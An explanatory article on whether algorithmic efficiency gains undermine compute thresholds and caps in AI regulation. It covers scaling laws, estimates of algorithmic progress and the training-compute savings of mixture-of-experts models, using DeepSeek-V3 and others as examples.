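# Do new architectures and more efficient algorithms make compute and data caps on AI obsolete?

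## What do compute and data limits on AI restrict?

Compute limits on artificial intelligence are legal rules based on how much computation goes into an AI system. Most use the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model, and a few use the number of chips. The United States introduced the first one by executive order in October 2023 and withdrew it in January 2025. The European Union, California and New York have put similar thresholds into their laws, and campaigners who want to halt the most advanced AI have drafted treaties that would ban training runs above a fixed size.

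All these rules rely on the tendency of models built the same way to perform better when trained with more compute. If researchers find a way to reach the same performance with less compute, a limit set at a fixed number of operations restricts less than it did. Some critics conclude that such limits will soon be worthless. How far they are right depends first on what the limits measure.

### Training compute, tokens and loss

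A language model consists of parameters, adjustable numbers that often run to hundreds of billions, and an architecture, the fixed arrangement of calculations that turns an input into a prediction. The model processes text as tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. During training, the model predicts a token, and software compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Loss is the average error on text held back from training. It is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a loss of 2 is equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely tokens.

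Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, usually given in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is easily confused with speed, which is the number of operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second; in a week at that speed, it would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

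For a language model a short rule gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

In the rule C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six arises because, for every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition to make the prediction, and computing the correction takes about four more operations. (The rule ignores the compute used to compare tokens with each other, which is small unless the texts are very long.) Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The Austrian regulator RTR arrived at the same figure, according to *Neu*, an article in the trade magazine Digital Magazin.

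How much performance does that buy? Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind answered with a scaling law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The loss L is the sum of a floor E, which no model can remove because human text is partly unpredictable, a penalty for having too few parameters (N), and a penalty for training on too few tokens (D). The penalties shrink as N and D grow, but ever more slowly. The DeepMind fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. A later re-analysis at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, changed α to about 0.35 and β to about 0.37.

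A limit on training compute would have treated two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, almost alike, although Chinchilla performed better in tests. DeepMind trained Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens of text, using about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. It used nearly the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula also favors Chinchilla, giving it a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936, compared with 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993 for Gopher.

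If a developer always picks the best split between N and D, the loss above the floor is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), or about C^(−0.15) with the DeepMind numbers. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 30% of that loss, or about a third with the re-estimated exponents. A model trained at a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have the same advantage over one trained at a threshold of 10^25, if the developers used the same methods.

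A compute limit caps only the product ND in the formula. A, B, α and β depend on the architecture, the training method and the quality of the data. A method that shrinks A or B lowers the loss under the same limit, and one that raises α or β gives an advantage that grows with the size of the run.

Loss improves fairly smoothly with more compute, but performance on real tasks improves less smoothly, according to the law-journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. The article replies that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter, since a sum is either right or wrong.

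### Architecture, objective and sparsity

People often use the term "new architectures" for several separate design choices. Strictly speaking, architecture is how information moves through the network. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all well-known language models, each token is compared directly with earlier tokens and draws information from them. A state-space model instead keeps a fixed-size memory and updates it with each token.

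The training objective is what the model learns to do. In self-supervised learning, the model learns to predict one part of unlabelled data from another, such as the next word from the words before it. Transformers and state-space language models both learn this way, so self-supervised learning is not an alternative to the transformer architecture.

Sparsity concerns how much of the network works on each token. A dense model uses all its parameters every time. A mixture of experts sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, and it is usually a transformer with some of its layers split up in this way. For such a model, N in the compute rule stands for the active parameters, those that one token uses. Suppose a developer trained a mixture of experts with 405 billion stored parameters, a tenth of them active, on the same text as Llama 3.1 405B. The count would drop from 3.8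 × 10^25 to 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European line for the most powerful models. (It would not automatically be as good as the dense model.)

None of these choices by itself takes a model outside the law. The definition quoted in the EU AI Act's *Article 51* covers models with "significant generality". It mentions self-supervision at scale only as an example and does not mention transformers. A developer who switches to a state-space model still has to count operations, and gains room under a limit only if the new design needs fewer operations for the same result.

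### Thresholds, caps and chip supply limits

A threshold triggers legal duties when training reaches a certain size, but larger training runs remain legal. A cap forbids training above a certain size. A chip supply limit restricts the hardware someone may buy, own or rent, regardless of how they use it. Newspapers tend to call all three "caps", but most of the numbers now in force are thresholds.

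The EU AI Act has two compute thresholds. Guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued in July 2025 use 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided that it can do general work; a weather model trained with that much compute does not count. The draft guidelines had suggested 10^22 (Orrick's *EU Commission*, 2025). Providers of general-purpose models must document their models and respect copyright. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk, and the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft and attack. A provider can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model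 below this threshold as posing systemic risk.

Article 51 also obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when technology requires it, and names algorithmic improvements as a possible reason. The public record shows no amendment so far. In August 2025, MLex reported that the Commission would brief member states on a plan for an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, whereas concern about efficient algorithms would suggest a lower one. A review was on the Commission's list for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but in April Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) found no commitment to a change. The AI Act amendment that took effect in July left the duties for general-purpose models on their original timetable, according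 to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In September, Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) still listed 10^25 as in force.

In the United States, compute thresholds have moved from federal to state rules. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations until President Trump revoked it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same threshold and require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

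Actual caps have so far only been proposed. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposed banning AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulating those above 10^21. His draft defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Read literally, this definition would exclude much of today's training, which runs largely in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. Heim and Koessler avoid the problem by counting operations of every type.

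The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published a stricter draft in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary*, every training run above 10^22 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Further training of an existing model would be illegal above 10^23 FLOP, and all training would be illegal above 10^24. By MIRI's count, about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, so both drafts would set the ceiling well below what companies have built.

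MIRI's draft would also require any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, to move into a monitored facility. A limit of this kind restricts operations per second, but the total still grows with time. At 40% of peak speed, a common rate for large runs, 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10^23 operations a year, so they would need five years to reach the ban's threshold of 10^24.

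The newest chip supply limit, already law, is a rule on rented computing power that the US Commerce Department issued in November 2026. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that they know will give a company based in China, Macau or certain other restricted countries access to more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the operations. An H100 scores roughly 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, which matches the newsletter ChinaTalk's calculation. At the same 40% of peak, such a cluster could perform just under 10^25 operations in a year. Data centres that already provide access above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, according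 to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

ChinaTalk doubts that the department will enforce the rule firmly, and notes that the rule does not currently cover data centres inside the United States. The rule also rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have given many countries a national allowance of chips, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

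| Instrument | Number | Unit | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 | training FLOP | threshold, set by guidelines | in application |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | training FLOP | threshold, open to rebuttal | in force, no change found |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | training operations | reporting threshold | revoked January 2025 |
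| California SB 53 | 10^26 | training operations | threshold | in force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | training operations | threshold | enacted, applies from January 2027 |
| Miotti's treaty draft | 10^21 regulated, 10^24 forbidden | training FLOP | threshold and cap | proposal |
| MIRI draft agreement | 10^22 monitored, 10^24 forbidden | training FLOP | threshold and cap | proposal |
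| US rental-compute rule | 12,000,000 (about 760 H100s) | total processing performance | chip supply limit, by licence | in force since 19 November 2026, open for comment |

The rows do not all count the same operations. The EU counts all operations that improve a model before release, including fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen dataset) and generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because the scaling laws describe that run and because outside firms often fine-tune a finished model many times.

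### Limits on data

None of the laws and drafts in the table caps the amount of training data, and we know of no other published proposal to do so. A data cap in the strict sense therefore seems hypothetical for now.

Existing rules on data are weaker than a cap. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act includes the size or quality of the data set, measured for example in tokens, among the criteria by which the Commission may designate a model as a systemic risk. Other criteria include the number of parameters, test results and the number of users. The Annex sets no figure for data size, which is considered as part of the overall assessment described in Recital 111.

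The revoked American order set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic code. Developers had to report these models at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. Because the threshold still measured compute, a developer could have used any amount of biological data without reporting it if the training run stayed below that threshold. Privacy and copyright law also restrict which data developers may use for training, but they don't limit the total amount.

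A true data cap, unlike a compute cap, would fix D in the scaling law. The third term would then stop shrinking, and no number of extra parameters or chips could bring the loss below E + B/D^β. At one trillion tokens, that minimum is about 1.87 under the DeepMind fit. A developer could get below it only by training a model that learns more from each token or by finding data that the cap did not count.

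### Why regulators chose size

The size of a training run is a crude measure of a model's danger. Heim and Koessler, who defend its use, write that tests of what a model can do, or estimates of its risk, would track the danger better. But nobody can test a model before it exists, whereas a developer can work out C before training starts, because a large run has to be planned and its chips reserved. The AI Act relies on this. Under its recitals, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, providers are expected to know in advance that they will cross the threshold, and a provider then has two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office.

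Outsiders can check how much compute a developer used. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, so it can confirm the total without seeing the customer's code. The tests a regulator might use instead of measuring compute require access to the model and a good deal of judgement.

Compute thresholds also have the advantage of applying to few developers. A training run of 10^25 or 10^26 operations costs many millions of dollars, so the duties apply to wealthy companies and not to universities or small firms. This advantage is already shrinking in Europe, where Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months.

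The last reason is that a compute limit is hard to evade. A developer who cuts compute to stay under the limit normally ends up with a weaker model, which is roughly what the regulator wanted. Heim and Koessler restrict this claim to "a given model architecture and training algorithm". They accept that better algorithms gradually lower the compute a capability needs, but see this as ordinary technical progress rather than evasion. They recommend using compute only as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely.

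Their argument therefore supports thresholds. If a threshold is slightly too high, some models avoid notification and testing until the regulator lowers it. A cap has no later stage for examining the model, so an outdated cap permits what it was meant to prevent. For this reason, Miotti's draft provides for lower limits over time, with a review at least once a year, and MIRI's would also restrict research into more efficient training methods.

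## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

Most researchers who have tried to measure it think the training compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year. But their estimates run from about 1.6× to 60× a year, a wide range for anyone setting a limit in FLOP. The compute needed would fall tenfold in about five years at the lowest rate and in about seven months at the highest. Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things.

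### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers express the value of a new training method as a compute-equivalent gain. Suppose an old method needs C_old FLOP to reach a certain loss, and a new method needs only C_new to reach the same loss. Then

gain = C_old / C_new

A gain of 3 means that the new method needs a third of the compute.

Two finished models rarely have exactly the same loss, so researchers train several models of different sizes with each method. They subtract the floor E from each model's loss and plot the result against training compute on logarithmic scales, where each method's best results lie close to a straight line. They then pick a loss and compare the compute at which each line reaches it. If the old method reaches that loss at 10^20 FLOP and the new one at 10^19, the gain is a factor of 10.

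If the lines are parallel, the gain is 10 everywhere, and a cheap test on small models is enough to find it. If the new line is steeper, the gain depends on where one looks. Write the two lines as

old: L − E = k₁C^(−p)  new: L − E = k₂C^(−q)

Setting the losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives

gain ∝ C^(1 − p/q)

where C is the compute of the old method. With equal slopes (p = q) the exponent is zero and the gain stays constant. With q larger than p, the gain keeps growing as the runs get larger. This is a scale-dependent gain, and no single number describes it.

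In 2020, Hernandez and Brown retrained 15 published image recognition models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a famous network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that this result depends on the choice of AlexNet as the target. Early methods can reach an easier target with a little extra compute, which makes progress look small, but they might need almost unlimited compute to reach a harder one, in which case better algorithms seem to explain nearly all the progress.

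### Estimates from published models

The best-known figure for language models is a threefold fall each year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), for which Anson Ho's team collected results from 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly older recurrent networks. They used the DeepMind scaling law, but replaced the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D with "effective" amounts that grow with the year of publication Y:

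N_eff = N·e^(α′(Y − Y₀))  D_eff = D·e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Here Y₀ is a reference year, and α′ and β′ are the estimated yearly growth rates. A 2020 model therefore counts as if it had more parameters and data than an identical model from 2015. The best fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. A reduction of about 3× a year compounds to roughly 20,000× over nine years.

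The formula treats all laboratories in a given year as equally good at training, which they are not. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, the fit can attribute the effect of one to the other. Parker Whitfill raised this objection and thinks true growth might be up to nine times slower. Ho himself calls the objection potentially devastating in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which also recalculates the interval with newer data and gets a much wider one, from 1.5× to 64× a year.

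Users and regulators don't care about loss, so later studies used benchmarks. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so old and new models have few tests in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this with a statistical model that puts the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark on one scale, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other. Their main method gives a fall of about 6× a year in the compute needed for a given capability. Two other methods applied to similar data give 10× and 20×, so the estimate varies about threefold with the choice of statistical method.

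The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and counts only those that reached a given level of capability with the least compute. On a trend line through these models, the compute needed falls by 16× to 60× a year. According to Epoch AI, the author's overall guess is 20×, near the low end of that range.

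| Study | Models | What it holds equal | Fall in compute per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | loss | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%, recalculated) |
| Ho and colleagues | many benchmarks combined | benchmark ability | 6× | 2–50× (95%, across model families) |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | benchmark ability, cheapest models only | 16–60× | 2–200× (80%, around the guess of 20×) |

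Extrapolating from a few models can give badly wrong estimates. As a warning, Ho cites GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain per month, or more than 200 million-fold per year. A comparison over a longer period gives a much lower rate. The small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, which implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year. Ho's best guess, including training after the main run, is 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. He adds that his estimate might change from day to day.

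### Catch-up progress and better data

The 3× and 60× estimates could both be roughly right. The 3× estimate comes from average loss across many models, while the 60× estimate measures catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to reproduce an existing capability. Catching up is easier than reaching a capability first because the developer knows what is possible and can often learn directly from the stronger model.

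Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can make catch-up progress very fast while adding little at the frontier. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the language model BERT's performance with about 3% of its training compute. That is a gain of more than 30×, but only if the compute used to train BERT is left out. The same method would not produce a model far better than BERT.

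Benchmark studies also capture improvements that barely affect loss. Models now receive extra training on reasoning problems, and Epoch estimated that for the first reasoning models this was equivalent to about 10× more compute on hard science and mathematics questions. Developers also train specifically for the tests, which makes progress look faster than it is in ordinary use.

Better training data seems to account for a large share of the rest. Beren Millidge argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), although he thinks changes to architectures and optimizers are starting to contribute more than they did from 2022 to 2024. Laboratories have replaced raw web pages with filtered text, expert-written examples and text generated by other models, and they spend billions of dollars a year on this. Ho finds this explanation plausible because the algorithms themselves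 have not changed enough to explain the gains. At 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but their designs do not differ by that much.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, directly compared the gains from newer data and newer training recipes. It used a public recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. Small models were trained on combinations of the two, with up to 10^19 FLOP per model, and scored on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest size, the 2025 data gave a 12.0× gain over the 2019 data, while the 2025 recipe gave a 3.7× gain over the 2019 recipe.

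The new data and the new recipe together gave 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years, less than the 44× that multiplying their separate gains of 12.0× and 3.7× would give. The 1.57× rate is the lowest of the yearly estimates. The experimenters explain that they tested no synthetic data, no human-written expert data and no later training, and that some inventions help only in larger models or with longer texts. On the other hand, filtering may help small models most, since they have little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large model can absorb a lot of it without much harm.

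### Where the 22,000× came from

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the gain in training efficiency implied by Ho's older study, which they estimate at 22,000× between 2012 and 2023. If dozens of inventions had each slightly reduced the compute needed for training, it should be possible to test them one at a time and multiply the results.

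They began with ablations, experiments that remove one component from a system to see how much it contributes. They trained a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured the extra compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Moving the normalization step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range, from after each layer to before it cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. The Adam optimizer, a rule for adjusting parameters during training, cut it by a factor of 1.67 compared with the simpler rule it replaced. A newer way of encoding word order gave a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function 1.17. Changes to the learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

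The improvements gave a smaller gain together than the product of their separate gains. For four changes made to the transformer after 2017, that product was 3.55×, but the measured gain was only 1.33×. For the full move from the older type of network to a modern transformer, the product was 21.7× and the measured gain 7.9×. Gundlach's team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run badly partly because the rest of the car doesn't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

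Some inventions were hard to test at this size, so the team took figures from other papers: about 2× for mixtures of experts, up to 1.68× for better tokenizers (the software that splits text into tokens) and up to 3× for better data. Together, these multiply the gain by roughly 10 at most. All the known inventions combined accounted for less than 100× on small models, which left a gap of more than 200×.

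The team looked for the rest in the change from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. It was the leading design for language before the transformer appeared in 2017. The team trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to about 20 million parameters for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. With training compute C, the transformer's loss above the floor fell as C^(−0.093) and the LSTM's as C^(−0.067), so the transformer's advantage grew with compute. The transformer needed 7.9× less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29× less to reach a loss of 4.4.

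*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the comparison in terms of compute, using the first version of the experiment. The transformer's gain was about 6× at 10^15 FLOP and 28× at 10^17. The gain therefore grew by a factor of 28/6 ≈ 4.7 over a hundredfold rise in compute, or about √4.7 ≈ 2.2 for each tenfold rise. The formula above gives nearly the same factor from the fitted slopes: 1 − 0.067/0.093 ≈ 0.28, and 10^0.28 ≈ 1.9.

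By contrast, the line for a transformer without the four later improvements had almost the same slope as the line for a modern one. The improvements only shifted the line slightly.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling

The second gain that grew with scale came from correcting how developers divided their compute between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to use most of any additional compute to add parameters and comparatively little to add data. They had tested only small models, left some parameters out of the count and used a fixed warm-up period that suited some runs better than others. DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected the advice in 2022, recommending that parameters and data grow at the same rate.

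We can use the scaling law from the first section to estimate how much compute the mistake wasted. Gopher, trained in the older style, has a predicted loss of 1.993. A model with half of Chinchilla's parameters and training data (35 billion parameters and 700 billion tokens) would have almost exactly the same loss. Training it would take about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP instead of Gopher's 5 × 10^23, a gain of about 3.4×.

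Gundlach and colleagues calculate a similar gain of 3.7× at the compute typical of notable models in 2023. At the small sizes that Kaplan's team tested, the two rules give similar results. The penalty for using the Kaplan rule grows with the size of the training run, but it stays below 10× for most of the range that developers now use. The calculation assumes that developers followed the Kaplan rule before 2022, and for many models, nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

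Extended to 2023 levels of compute, the pieces multiply as follows:

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Kaplan to Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

The exact total is 3,360×, and the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues revised this figure down from 6,930×, which appeared in their first version and in their abstract for ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference. Most of the difference comes from a lower estimate for the transformer. Their sensitivity range is 485× to 35,860×, so the total of 22,000× is still possible. Over eleven years, 3,360× comes to about 2.1× a year.

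The yearly rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach's team imagined a series of modern transformers with mixtures of experts, all using the same algorithms but each trained with more compute than the last. Compared with an LSTM, their efficiency seems to grow by 63% a year. Compared with an ordinary transformer, their advantage stays constant at 2×.

### Objections to the scale-dependent account

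The extrapolation is the weakest part, because the transformer runs stopped at about 10^18 FLOP and the LSTM runs below 10^17, while the conclusions concern models trained with 10^22 or 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic and notes that the slopes could change at larger sizes. Researchers have spent years tuning transformers, but the team found little published work on scaling LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper slope, which would shrink the gain at every larger size.

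The experiments also leave out many recent developments. They do not cover training after the main run, and the estimate for data comes from other papers. Ho points out that capabilities rose over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain with a theory based on scale. He thinks better data is the more likely reason.

Forethought accepts the main result but thinks it understates the role of scale. Gundlach's team treated the gain from mixtures of experts as a constant 2×, but later studies have found larger gains that grow with compute. Forethought is much less sure about performance on real tasks. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from successful attempts, hardly works on models too weak to ever succeed, so its benefits probably depend on scale too. But nobody has measured a gain at each level of compute, as Gundlach's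 team did for loss.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says that he has never trained a language model, agrees that the famous halving time of about eight months is mostly an artifact. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* he divides progress into five kinds:

- Improvements to the core learning algorithm, such as architectures and optimizers. Apart from the transformer itself, he puts these at less than 10× in total since 2018, or about 30% a year.
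- Methods that let a model handle long texts. He considers them very important but cannot put a number on them.
- Engineering that makes a given set of chips work faster. It has a ceiling, because no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time.
- Better data, including distillation.
- New abilities that have no obvious measure in saved compute, such as following instructions, reasoning at length, and working with images.

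Byrnes also criticizes Gundlach's accounting. The first version explained nearly all of Ho's estimate without including the methods for long texts, which must have contributed something, so he concludes that some of the other figures are slightly too high.

His breakdown helps separate falling costs from falling compute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has guessed that algorithms improve by about 4× a year. Byrnes suspects that this figure includes engineering that merely keeps larger clusters running well. If a company buys more chips, finds that they sit idle more often and then fixes the problem, it saves money. But its training run still takes the same number of operations, so a legal limit in FLOP would restrict it as much as before.

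Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's program for training a model that matches GPT-2 for about $73. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, so the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for 6× of this, better learning algorithms for 5×, engineering for 2.5× and better data for 8×. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations. Together they account for 40×, or about 1.7× a year, which is close to the 1.57× from the experiment on Patel's site. But the split is a guess, and both comparisons involve very small models.

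### What scale dependence means for a cap at 10^24 FLOP

MIRI's draft agreement cites the threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability as a reason to restrict research on algorithms as well as capping training runs. Forethought thinks this reason is weaker than it looks. During the years behind the threefold estimate, the compute used for notable models was growing by about 4× a year, and part of the measured progress came from using the transformer in ever larger runs, so that part would stop under a cap.

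Forethought used the first version of Gundlach's figures to show how much efficiency gains depend on whether a developer's compute grows. Between 2017 and 2025, the gain over an LSTM reached 21,400× for developers whose compute kept growing, which means efficiency doubled about every 7 months. For a developer stuck at 10^18 FLOP, the gain was 155×, a doubling about every 13 months. Even this slower rate depends almost entirely on the switch to the transformer, which developers can't make again.

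Developers capped at 10^24 FLOP could still get much larger efficiency gains than small models do. If the transformer's gain over the LSTM, 28× at 10^17 FLOP, kept doubling with every tenfold rise in compute, it would be about 28 × 2^7 ≈ 3,600× at 10^24 and 14,300× at 10^26. (The revised slopes and totals would make these numbers smaller.) A developer held to the cap would then have a quarter of the gain available at 10^26. But developers at 10^24 already use transformers, so their existing results include this gain and it does not loosen the cap any further.

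A new method would loosen the cap if it beat today's transformers at 10^24 FLOP. The LSTM experiments are little help in predicting that, because they stopped six or seven orders of magnitude below the cap. A method whose performance improves faster with compute might give a 3× gain at the cap and a 100× gain in some much larger run, so the cap would block most of its benefit. Another method might give its full benefit at 10^24 FLOP. Developers might also miss a method whose advantage appears only in larger runs, so the effect of a cap depends partly on whether progress needs large experiments.

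Better data could weaken the cap's effect without more scale. If filtering helps small models most, a cap might even make filtering more valuable, since developers who cannot add compute have a strong reason to improve their text instead. A developer could reproduce what existing models above the cap can do by training on their outputs, where those remained available. The catch-up estimates of 16× to 60× a year would then be the closer guide to how fast the required compute falls. For abilities that no model has yet reached, a rate nearer the 1.6× to 3× estimates seems more plausible, although nobody has measured that rate at 10^24 FLOP with compute held fixed.

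## How much training compute do sparse networks save?

A sparse network probably needs between a half and a seventh of the training compute of a dense network with the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a saving of 2×, and a larger study found about 7× in its main test. Mixtures of experts account for nearly all of the saving. Sparse attention and setting weights to zero have so far saved much less training compute.

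### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A transformer is a stack of blocks with two parts each. Attention draws information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces that feed-forward network with many alternatives, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, describe the version that DeepSeek-V3 uses. A token reaches the layer as a list of numbers x, and the layer then does the following:

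1. The router compares x with a learned list of numbers for each expert i, which gives a score s_i between 0 and 1.
2. It adds a small bias b_i to each score and selects the K experts with the highest totals.
3. It divides the original scores of the selected experts by their sum, which gives weights g_i that add up to 1.
4. The selected experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs f_i(x) using those weights.

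As a formula, with both sums running over the selected experts only:

y = Σ g_i f_i(x)  where g_i = s_i / Σ s_j

Suppose four experts score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, K is 2 and all biases are zero. For this token, the router selects experts 1 and 2 and skips experts 3 and 4, and the output is 0.6 f₁(x) + 0.4 f₂(x).

Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts then improve fastest and attract even more tokens, while the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. To prevent this, the software lowers the bias of overused experts and raises the bias of underused ones after each training step. If expert 2 has fallen to a bias of −0.1 and expert 3 has risen to 0.1, their totals are 0.5 and 0.6, so the same token now goes to experts 1 and 3. The weights still come from the original scores. Older systems instead added a penalty for imbalance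 to the training loss.

Many models also have a shared expert that processes every token. DeepSeek-V3 has one shared expert and 256 others, of which the router selects 8 for each token, so about 3.5% of its experts are active at a time. The share of active parameters is higher, at 5.5%, because attention and a few other components always run.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the European threshold

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, having trained it under American chip controls. The model stores 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule C ≈ 6ND gives

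6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A dense model with 671 billion parameters, trained on the same text, would have needed about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold.

Sparsity saved DeepSeek less than a factor of 18 in training compute, because a dense model with all 671 billion parameters would also have been better. On the same 14.8 trillion tokens, the DeepMind scaling law predicts a loss of 1.81 for that model and 1.88 for a dense model with 37 billion parameters. A mixture of experts with 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion, like DeepSeek-V3, should fall in between. The fair comparison is with a dense model that has the same loss as DeepSeek-V3, but as far as we know nobody has trained one.

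If sparsity cut DeepSeek's training compute by a factor of more than about 3, it kept the model below the legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP. With a smaller saving, a dense model of equal loss would also have stayed below the threshold.

### Measured savings at equal loss

The most direct measurements come from the Chinese company Ant Group. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and calculated the compute-equivalent gain described in the previous section, C_dense / C_moe at equal loss. In the main experiment, they varied the number of experts while holding the operations per token constant, using training budgets from 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. They also worked out a suitable learning rate and batch size for each budget, since settings that suit dense models can handicap sparse ones. Loss fell with every increase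 in the number of experts, up to the sparsest design they tried, which had 0.8% of its experts active.

They then tested their predictions on a larger pair of models. Ling-mini-beta, a mixture of experts, has 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active, while the dense model has 6.1 billion. Both trained on the same trillion tokens, so the dense model needed about 7.2 times as much compute. Their final losses were within about 0.01 of each other, and the sparse model averaged 45.5 on 34 benchmarks, compared with 44.0 for the dense one.

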